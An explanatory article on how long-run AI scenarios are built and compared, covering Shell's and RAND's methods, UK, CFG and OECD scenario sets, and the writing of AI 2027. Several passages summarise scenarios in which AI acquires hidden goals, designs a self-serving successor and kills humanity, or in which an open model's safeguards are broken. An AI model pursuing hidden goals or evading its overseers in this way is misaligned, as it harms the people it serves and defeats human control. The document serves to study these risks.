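# Best and Worst Long-Run Outcomes from Advanced AI: How Scenarios Are Built, Compared and Misread

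## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future might unfold, but not necessarily of the most likely future. Armed forces, companies and governments have written scenarios since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers now write them about artificial intelligence (AI), describing what a society with very capable machines might look like, how it might get there, and how well or badly people might fare.

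A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen. "There is a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035" is a forecast, and at the end of 2035 anyone can check whether the event happened. A scenario is a story about how events might unfold. Suppose that in 2031 two firms release systems that can run an accounts department without supervision. Banks and insurers stop hiring graduates within a year or so, income-tax receipts fall, and governments that had counted on the money borrow instead. By 2035 AI does most office work, and the main political dispute is about who owns the machines. This story has no probability attached. It is useful because it raises questions, such as whether banks would really move so fast, or what a finance ministry should do in 2032 if events seemed to be heading that way.

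Officials have tended to neglect forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research institute RAND. They argue that an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether any course of action would change that chance. They would rather have forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of a capability would change under a different investment policy. They would also have governments plan for AI as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, working out a response without waiting for agreement on the war's probability.

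A forecast has one great advantage over a scenario, because events can prove it wrong. Someone who makes many 20 percent forecasts earns some trust if about a fifth of them come true, and a scenario writer has no easy way to earn trust like this. The advantage is smaller for AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, too few forecasts about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most paid work) have reached their target dates for anyone to judge the forecasters.

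### Paths and end states

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) documents decades of complaints from scholars that "scenario" has no agreed meaning. To find ten years of computing papers that use scenarios, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues had to search for twelve phrases, from "scenario building" to "speculative design" (*Scenarios in Computing Research*, 2025). They screened 555 records and rejected 183 at the first pass because the papers were not about building scenarios. Often the word meant something much narrower, such as a fixed set of road conditions for testing a self-driving car.

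The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* gives one of the more careful definitions. It defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions, written to inform decisions under uncertainty. Forecasts also fit this definition, so *Global-Change Scenarios* adds some traits that are more common in scenarios. A scenario covers many features of the future at once, and these must be consistent with each other. It is a sketch, with enough detail for knowledgeable readers to find it realistic but not so much that they lose the pattern. Scenarios usually come in sets, most often of three or four, because the differences between them represent the uncertainty. Scenario writers also claim less confidence than forecasters do. They still need a rough judgment of probability, even if nobody writes down a number, because somebody has to decide that a scenario is likely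 enough to deserve busy people's attention.

Writers also disagree about whether a scenario is a trajectory, the path of events and conditions through which a society moves over time, or an end state, the lasting condition to which a trajectory leads. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who developed the method, meant a trajectory, a hypothetical sequence of events from the present to some future. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) says that in the 1970s Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell changed the meaning to a set of alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. *The Current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) describes a narrower usage, in which only stories about alternative futures count as scenarios, not all descriptions of them.

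Wilson's team pictured the American consumer market of 1980, which is a snapshot at one date rather than a lasting condition. Very different trajectories can pass through the same snapshot. A society in which one company owns nearly all the capable AI might be heading toward a dictatorship or toward an antitrust case against that company. A scenario about long-run outcomes therefore needs a trajectory and an argument about where it settles, if it settles anywhere.

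### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

*The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) sets out the terms futurists use to classify ideas about the future. A possible future *might* happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive. A plausible future *could* happen on today's understanding of physics and society. A probable future is *likely* to happen, usually because current trends lead to it. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferred futures are those that people think *should* happen. They can fall into any of the other classes, since one person may want what is already likely and another may want something far-fetched.

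These classes are all judgments that people make in the present, and they change. The Moon landing started as preposterous and moved through most of the classes before it happened. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over which class a given future belongs to. Some readers find an extinction scenario plausible, while others put it in the same class as warp drive.

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, while a normative scenario starts from a future that somebody thinks should happen, and its author works out how to reach it. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, make the same distinction and add a predictive type, for what will happen. They grant that Kahn would have rejected calling a prediction a scenario, but they keep the usage because many practitioners talk that way. A predictive scenario is so close to a forecast that calling it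 a scenario adds little.

Normative scenarios mostly rely on backcasting, which means starting from a chosen future and working back to the steps that would lead there. This tests whether the target is feasible and what it would cost. It works for disasters as well, since an analyst can start from a future that everyone would hate and work out how to avoid it. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program also argues that backcasting can limit bias. Analysts can skew a scenario towards a policy they favour, and putting their values openly into the target makes those values less likely to influence the reasoning about means. This probably helps, but it does not make the exercise neutral, because somebody still decides which futures to describe. Barnett and colleagues quote the social scientist Cynthia Selin, who considers scenarios "always selective and political" even when their authors aim at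 objectivity.

Discussions of the best and worst outcomes of AI mix the two kinds. Calling an outcome "best" is a value judgment, while whether any trajectory leads there is a question about the world. A reader can accept either part of such a scenario and reject the other.

### Deep uncertainty

A probability presupposes a list of outcomes. With a die the list has six entries. John Verdon, in a comment under Voros's essay, objected on this ground to the whole idea of a "probable" future, since nobody has such a list for a society. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described the predicament more exactly under the name of deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

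- which models describe how the main forces shaping the future interact;
- which probabilities to put on the important variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Advanced AI seems to meet all of these conditions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Probability estimates are also unstable. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Deployment time explains some of the 69-year gap, but a change of wording within a single definition could also move the answers by ten to fifteen years. People also disagree about values, including whether a world in which nobody needs to work would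 be a good one. Researchers disagree even about the range of outcomes, since some consider human extinction a serious possibility and others think it belongs in fiction.

Under these conditions, a confident prediction can do harm. Lempert (2025), writing about policy in general in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The main case for scenarios is that planners who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that a story is coherent and that they would be unprepared for it, which is enough to start work.

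Lempert and colleagues credit scenario planning with considering several views of the future, but they argue that the long term holds so many plausible futures that any small number of stories is bound to be wrong. They would have a computer generate hundreds to millions of scenarios instead. Their objection is strong against a planner who prepares for exactly three futures. It is weaker if the purpose of a story is to expose what an organisation has failed to think about, which is closer to what the method's founders had in mind.

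### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

The scenario method grew out of war games. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, chiefly at RAND, began running similar exercises on international crises, in which players responded to a sketch of a difficult but plausible situation. They called the sketch a "scenario", a word from film and theatre for a brief outline of plot and character. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's account, the exercises served as rehearsals because a real crisis would probably develop too fast for anyone to think it through.

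Kahn worked at RAND in those years and later helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* sets out the approach. The analyst describes in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation in question, and looks for points where a critical choice would send events another way. Supplying details forces the analyst to consider matters they would skip in an abstract discussion.

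Critics complained that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises and plots. The Hudson text replies that planners are responsible for the ways things go wrong, and that real politics provides many of them. Critics also complained that scenarios may be divorced from reality. The text replies that a scenario is not a prediction and that nobody yet knows the reality in question. This second reply is only partly convincing, because the text concedes that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out, and a vivid story about one danger can easily draw attention away from the others.

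Shell took up scenarios because its planners had stopped trusting their own forecasts. Wack (1985), a retired Shell planner, argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

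The first scenarios didn't help much either. In France, where Wack then worked, the planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's willingness to open up the oil market, to get four scenarios. These led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. But the planners did learn that some things that look uncertain are already settled. Wack called these predetermined elements and gave the example of a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges, after which something extraordinary will almost certainly happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at the cities downstream in the days after that.

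Shell's planners looked for events that had already happened and would later affect the oil market. They examined the producing countries one at a time. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, which gave it a reason to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia had oil to spare but could not usefully spend the income. The planners concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a great need for money, so none had a motive to supply all the oil that the industrial countries expected to buy.

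In September 1972 the planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In one, supply was disrupted when a price agreement was renegotiated in 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, but the planners wrote this family mainly to show how much luck that would take. One of its scenarios required three very unlikely conditions at once: huge finds in every oil province, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity to make up for lost supply. Management was impressed enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and to warn governments. The oil embargo began in the autumn of 1973.

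This episode made the method famous, but Wack's account should be read with care because he was describing his own work. His scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, and by his own account no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. By 1973 the planners regarded a steep price rise as certain, with only its timing and size still open, which is a forecast by any ordinary definition. Harvard Business Review (2013) nonetheless holds that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. Wack would have agreed, since he had come to think that the real product was a change in the managers' picture of the world, without which even a good document had little effect. His sequel, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), opens with a futurist's set of six scenarios, which Wack, when pressed, called impenetrable.

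### Advanced AI and the long run

Advanced AI means AI able to do most or all human cognitive work. Its upper end is superintelligence, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Alignment does not guarantee a good outcome, because they may intend something terrible. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) sketches one dystopia in which a ruthless few rule through robot armies and propaganda tailored to each person. The machines there may be doing exactly what their owners want. In another, superintelligent systems that nobody managed to align make the planet uninhabitable through relentless optimisation.

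How close such systems are is a question for forecasters, and their answers have been moving. In early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put the arrival of AGI in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, among them leaders of the foremost AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years. The surveyed researchers' date of 2047 was later than either, but a survey only one year before had put it thirteen years later still. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, under human direction and fact-checking.)

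Most official AI scenarios, including the UK government's, stop at 2030, which is about when advanced AI will arrive if the shortest estimates are right. The best and worst long-run outcomes concern centuries. Lempert and colleagues found that systematic quantitative work in policy analysis generally rarely looks more than a few decades ahead, partly because well-known failures, such as not foreseeing the end of the Cold War, had persuaded people that nobody could do so credibly. People who do discuss the far future of AI tend to go straight to utopia or ruin. Avin calls this habit "the half pipe of doom", a name borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy, and asks for more attention to the outcomes in between.

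The writer of a long-run scenario has to explain which conditions would last, but doesn't need a year-by-year story up to 2500, which nobody could make believable. For example, a scenario might end in 2030 with one company controlling nearly all advanced AI. If courts, rivals or voters could break that control by 2040, the scenario describes a bad decade, but if nobody could, it may describe the next several centuries. The second case is called lock-in, a condition in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Wack's predetermined elements do not cover such long periods. The flood at Rishikesh is predictable because the water is already on its way, but the water is soon gone. Extinction lasts by itself, but any other condition will last for centuries only if something keeps renewing it. The writer has to identify what that is, perhaps an institution that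 picks its own successors or a weapon that no rival can match.

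## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

Scenario builders usually begin by listing what they do not know. They set aside the items that hardly matter and those that are more settled than they look, as Shell's planners did with oil reserves. The remaining items are the critical uncertainties, factors that strongly shape the future and whose course is unknown. For advanced AI, these might include how capable the systems become, how many organisations can build them, and whether governments cooperate. Each combination of answers describes a different future, so each added factor multiplies the number of futures. Readers can take in only a handful of scenarios, so the builders have to discard nearly all the combinations.

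### The two-by-two grid

One solution is to keep only the two factors that analysts consider most important and most uncertain. They take two opposite extremes of each factor and write a story for each of the four combinations. Wack's team in France did this with gas supply and government policy. Workshops often still use this method, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026).

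Suppose the factors are capability (below human level or far beyond it) and the number of leading developers (few or many). Combining them gives a grid of four boxes, with one story for each, and the stories are certain to differ clearly. But every other factor can still vary within a box. The box for few developers and AI far beyond human level includes both a world where two firms work under a treaty with inspectors and a world where two hostile governments race each other towards war. A planner would want to prepare for these differently. The writer has no basis in the grid for choosing between them, and will probably pick whichever comes to mind first.

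The research group Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason by hand through all the combinations of up to about four to six factors. In a study of EU competition law that the group reviews, Hua and Belfield's factors gave 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one factor at a time. This misses effects that appear only when factors combine. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if alignment turns out to be easy.

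### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of the values of several factors and removing those that contradict themselves. The steps are:

1. Choose the factors.
2. Give each factor a few possible values.
3. Take every pair of values from different factors and ask whether both could be true in the same world.
4. Remove every combination that contains an impossible pair.
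5. Select a few of the remaining combinations that contrast with each other.
6. Write a narrative for each, explaining how the world got there and what it is like.

An invented example has three factors. Capability is below human level, about human level or far beyond it. Leading developers are few or many. Cooperation between governments is low or high. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 16 pairs of values to check: six of capability with developers, six of capability with cooperation, and four of developers with cooperation.

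Suppose the analysts decide that AI far beyond human level cannot coexist with many leading developers, because only a few could afford the computing power. That rules out two combinations. They also decide that many developers cannot coexist with high cooperation, because an agreement covering so many would fail. That rules out three combinations, one of which was already excluded, so eight remain. Six of the eight have few developers, with every mix of capability and cooperation. The other two have many developers, low cooperation, and AI at or below human level.

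The analysts might keep three of these: many rivals with modest AI, a few cooperating developers with human-level AI, and a few hostile developers with AI far beyond human level. If they care about the best outcomes, they would want a fourth, in which AI goes far beyond human level and governments cooperate.

In this small example, reading through the 12 combinations would be quicker than checking 16 pairs. But ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations and only 405 pairs. However many factors there are, a mistaken judgment about one pair can remove many futures at once, and with ten factors it can remove thousands. Even in the small example, ruling out the combination of many developers and high cooperation is doubtful, since many airlines follow common safety rules.

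### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, combined workshops with morphological analysis to prepare for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the process, to which over 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and global cooperation. It treated some other trends that seemed more certain, such as a few companies staying at or near the frontier, as the background to every scenario, much as Wack did with his predetermined elements.

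GO-Science turned each of the five uncertainties into an axis with two extreme but plausible ends for 2030. The capability axis, for instance, ran from gradual improvement under human oversight to an early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. Taking one end from each axis gives 32 combinations. GO-Science tested each end against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts then voted, which helped GO-Science choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

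GO-Science admitted that two-ended axes are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but said that it needed them to reach a manageable number of scenarios and that it restored the detail when it wrote the narratives. This defence is partly fair, since the finished scenarios are scored from 1 to 5 on each axis and several scores are in the middle. But by then GO-Science had already used the simplified axes to choose which futures to consider.

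By 2026, chatbots had developed into agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves, the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of its Western rivals' costs, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, therefore replaced the old scenarios and revised the factors behind them. Reviewers had pointed out that the "use" factor mixed two questions, how widely people use AI and how this affects jobs, so GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth factor. It also moved constraints such as computing power from the access factor to the capability factor, which they affect more directly. Each factor now has a five-point scale, which in principle allows 15,625 combinations, although four of the five new scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones.

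| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation | Closest 2023 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
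| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

A 5 for access means that many companies compete and anyone can afford the best systems, and a 5 for security means that AI generally does what its operators intend. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. (The annex that compares the two sets gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, not a 3.)

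In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations keep AI under close control. GO-Science lowered the adoption score from 2 in the earlier AI Disappoints scenario, to show the least use that anyone could plausibly expect. AI is equally limited in Open Frontier, but freely available models are nearly as good as the best, which helps both small businesses and criminals. GO-Science cut this scenario's capability score from 3 in the earlier version to 1, to show a slowdown. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, employers replace office workers on a large scale, and much of the profit leaves Britain. GO-Science raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because jobs could not disappear on that scale unless a great many firms adopted AI.

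Take-Off combines two of the 2023 scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI, which GO-Science thought overlapped. In it, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, has picked up hidden goals during training, and controls critical systems because the people in charge dismissed warnings during an arms race. Take-Off scores 1 for safety, compared with 4 for the Knife's Edge scenario.

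GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards. It is the most attractive of the five scenarios, but its AI reaches a capability of only 3. Now that Knife's Edge is gone, none of the five combines the most capable AI with good security. A minister who reads them all could easily mistake this omission for evidence that very capable AI has to be dangerous.

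### From fourteen factors to one

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* took the method much further. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors, including the type of AI, the region that leads, and how companies coordinate on safety. Together these had 47 possible values, giving 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to read through, but they contain only about a thousand pairs of values. The researchers asked experts for forecasts on each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. They called them "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

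Convergence Analysis objects that the clusters can only be as accurate as the experts' forecasts. Another drawback is that the clusters show what experts already expect, so they are probably more useful for summarizing expert opinion than for finding surprises.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. CFG eliminated some of these by checking pairs and triplets of answers and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

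CFG's *The future of AI* then arranges the results along two axes. The first is the pace of progress, which is either fast, because AI automates research, or gradual. The second is whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors. The five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The report built these scenarios from the nine questions and uses the axes to help readers find their way around them.

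At the other extreme, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, varied a single factor, the pace of AI progress. Their working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, appeared in February 2026. It has four trajectories:

- Progress stalls. AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. It can do tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
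- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues. AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, but it still learns poorly on the job.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own plans as it pursues broad goals.

Hobbs and colleagues derived these four trajectories from published research, expert interviews, foresight exercises and extrapolated trends. They score each trajectory on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, and describe two variants of each, such as "Forgetful AI" for continued progress. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four. Like GO-Science and CFG, they assign no probabilities.

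The OECD paper used information up to October 2025. In its first trajectory, progress stalls at a level that leading models have since passed, though they could still stall at a higher one. GO-Science's set of scenarios, published four months after the OECD's, includes no such stall, because even its lowest capability score means substantial further progress.

These projects are not independent confirmation of one another. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, gave CFG feedback on its scenarios, and is among the outside experts GO-Science thanks for reviews and advice. The most advanced trajectories from the OECD and GO-Science both include robots that "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". The people who build these scenarios belong to a fairly small community, so they may share blind spots as well as insights.

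### How the choice of factors decides the result

Scenarios in a set can differ only in the factors their builders chose. In 2023, GO-Science used one factor for both the use of AI and its effect on jobs, so its scores could not describe a world where nearly everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs. In its 2026 set, GO-Science split that factor in two, which made such a scenario possible without requiring any change in the labour market. Augmented Growth, which scores 4 for adoption and 2 for labour displacement, is close to that world.

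Unlike GO-Science, CFG left job losses out of its nine factors because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes, which another factor already partly covers. If two factors nearly always move together, most of their combinations are implausible and the second adds little variety. According to GO-Science's own glossary, factors should be independent of each other, although its evidence annex says that heavy labour displacement requires high adoption. Both choices are defensible, because leaving job losses out makes the combinations more meaningful, while including them covers something that voters and finance ministries will care about.

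GO-Science accepts that its factors do not suit every purpose and encourages departments to adapt them. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, decided that the question for hospitals was how to use advanced AI rather than whether it would exist, so it assumed high capability and kept only the three scenarios in which AI is highly capable.

None of these projects includes a factor for whether a situation could later be reversed. GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario and warns that some advantages may become entrenched, but it did not consider how long they would last when selecting the scenarios. This omission hardly matters for policy up to 2030, but it is a serious gap for long-run outcomes, because a bad decade could score the same as lock-in on every factor.

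### Contradictions and judgment

Checking pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when three things are true together. For example, CFG ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no agreement between governments, although any two of these are compatible. "Clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, and "narrow US lead" means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both can be true if the front-runner is an international consortium, but that would require an agreement between governments.

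Even this is not quite a contradiction. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer would be behind it, and all three conditions would hold if read literally. CFG assumed that no Chinese developer would have such a lead, perhaps reasonably in 2025, so the apparent contradiction depends partly on a judgment about China.

CFG's other published cuts depend more openly on judgment. It removed scenarios where powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. This excludes a fairly good future, but the code printed beside the explanation removes the opposite case, in which the guardrails fail. CFG also removed scenarios where AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved, because alignment would be less urgent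 there. Taken literally, this excludes every future in which progress stalls before anyone solves alignment.

In its last cut, CFG removed the combination of an escalating arms race between the US and China and no automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario comes close to this combination, with limited AI, rival American and Chinese blocs, and conflict in East Asia. The two groups of experts judged nearly the same combination differently because the factors can interact in more than one way. GO-Science notes that very capable AI could drive an arms race, but also that it could bring countries together.

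The four cuts, applied literally, leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG reduced these to about ten by deciding which futures were similar enough to merge. In the UK exercise, the checks reduced 32 combinations to 13, and a vote made the final selection.

CFG acknowledges that people differ over what is plausible or relevant, and it offers its method as a record of what it did, not as a procedure for others to repeat. It also asked 20 outside experts for criticism, excluding anyone with a direct industry affiliation. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts argued for a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings. This consultation is good evidence that CFG was not careless, but weaker evidence that it avoided shared assumptions, because several of the experts came from groups that write AI scenarios themselves, including the AI Futures Project,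 which wrote *AI 2027*.

A related method, cross-impact balance, asks experts how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another. A computer then searches for combinations of values that support one another. Because the method adds up the influences of all the other factors on each one, it can catch some conflicts that checking pairs separately would miss. It still depends on experts to choose the factors, score the influences and select the scenarios. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes that a single language model play the whole panel in all three tasks. This would be cheaper, produce written reasons for each judgment, and let analysts rerun the exercise with different assumptions. But simulated experts played by one model may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be very weak evidence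 that they are right.

### Leaving out the government's own choices

GO-Science wrote both sets of scenarios without any new British government policy so that officials could test their own ideas against them. If a scenario already included a successful AI law, officials could not use it to test whether that law would help. Most of the experts thought that a good future would require policy, so GO-Science deliberately left any largely benign scenario out of its 2023 set, which made the set's tone much darker.

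The scenarios hide the influence their readers could have. A minister who sees five worlds in which the British government has done nothing for years, which GO-Science itself calls implausible, may mistake them for the only futures available. GO-Science replies that a better future is possible and recommends backcasting as one way to use the scenarios, though it also warns against overstating what any single government can do. This reply works for officials who carry out the exercises, but people who read only the summaries won't see it.

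The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes nations have set shared safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario implicitly includes a British policy. It is also the most favourable scenario of the set, and the two facts may be connected.

CFG instead made an international safety agreement one of its nine factors, which lets readers compare worlds with and without such an agreement. Convergence Analysis observes that a factor that is fixed for one actor may be a choice for another. Scenario builders could therefore mark the factors their audience controls and vary them separately. This would produce more scenarios, but readers could see what their own decisions change.

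### Getting from a combination to a story

A combination of values describes a situation but doesn't explain how it came about. Abdelwahed and colleagues criticize both morphological analysis and cross-impact balance for this, and they built a program that searches for sequences of events instead. It starts from the state of the world on a given date, with rules for what each actor can do, and finds the different outcomes that a limited number of events can produce. With six countries as of January 2021 and at most five events, it produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of the 15 pairs actually went to war by January 2026, and all three were among those five. The result is encouraging, but the paper came out after those wars had begun, so knowing what happened could have influenced how Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the countries and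 wrote the rules.

CFG wrote its stories by hand, year by year, and related scenarios share an opening until an event divides them. In Plateau, that event is a huge training run in 2027 by a fictional company, FrontierAI. If the new system is only slightly better, investors leave, and people slowly learn to make good use of cheap, modest AI. If the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards that December, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack companies and local governments.

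## Writing one scenario step by step

CFG fixed each combination of answers before it wrote the story, so its writers knew roughly where the story had to end. A writer can also start from the present, with no ending in mind, and keep asking what would happen next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used this forward method to imagine the arrival of superintelligence. Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works backward. Kokotajlo's team came close to this method in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the world might get through the same events safely.

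### Writing forward: AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. He and his co-authors first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then wrote each later period as a consequence of the one before it until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies involved.

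Starting again has a practical advantage over editing. Suppose a writer gets to 2027 and finds that everything depends on how closely a government has been watching one company. The chapter on 2025 should have dealt with this, but if the writer revises only that chapter, everything after it will still be based on the old version.

"AI 2027" aims to be specific enough for events to prove it wrong. Its leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres, which will let it train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. Readers can later check whether a real company did something similar.

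In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable as personal assistants but already useful for programming and research. OpenBrain puts its agents to work on AI research, which produces better agents that do the research even faster. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. China is close behind. Then evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest system is misaligned, and the people overseeing the company have to decide whether to keep using it. The two endings differ in what they decide.

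In the "race" ending they carry on, because stopping might let China take the lead. The system designs a successor that serves its own goals, the government comes to rely on it, and the AI kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises it, the United States centralises its computing power and brings outside overseers and researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to systems whose written reasoning people can read, which lets people catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the United States negotiates a deal that gives China resources in space.

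The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for it, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown is only partly hopeful, because a small committee ends up directing the most powerful technology in history. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, describes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

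The endings share the same history up to one decision, so a reader can see what that decision changes. But the story does not branch at its other turning points, so a reader does not learn what would have happened if OpenBrain had not had a lead to lose, or if the agents had stopped improving in 2026.

### The most likely year and the median

The title misled many readers about the authors' forecast. When the scenario came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to clarify this.

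The most likely arrival year and the median can differ a lot when delays are easier to imagine than early arrivals. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50 percent then. This forecaster also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

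The forward method probably makes the problem worse, because a story can move too fast overall even if the timing of each step looks plausible. For example, a story might have ten steps, each of which will most likely take three months but could easily take a year. If the writer always picks the most likely duration, the story will span 30 months. The real sequence would probably take longer, because at least a few steps would run late.

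### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in a shorter scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. His team says it got many things wrong but foresaw AI models that write out their reasoning before answering, the use of more computing power while a model answers, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. That is a good record for such an early attempt, although the scoring was not independent.

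The same caution applies to *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, rewrote the team's text in a livelier style. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. He doesn't list its incorrect predictions alongside the correct ones, so this is more praise than an assessment of its accuracy.

A more exact prediction concerned the length of programming tasks that AI can complete alone, which the research group METR measures by how long the same tasks take a person. This length had been growing exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that growth would become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. This was controversial, and one of the scenario's most important predictions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it seems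 to be coming true, but that it is hard to be sure because the best systems are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

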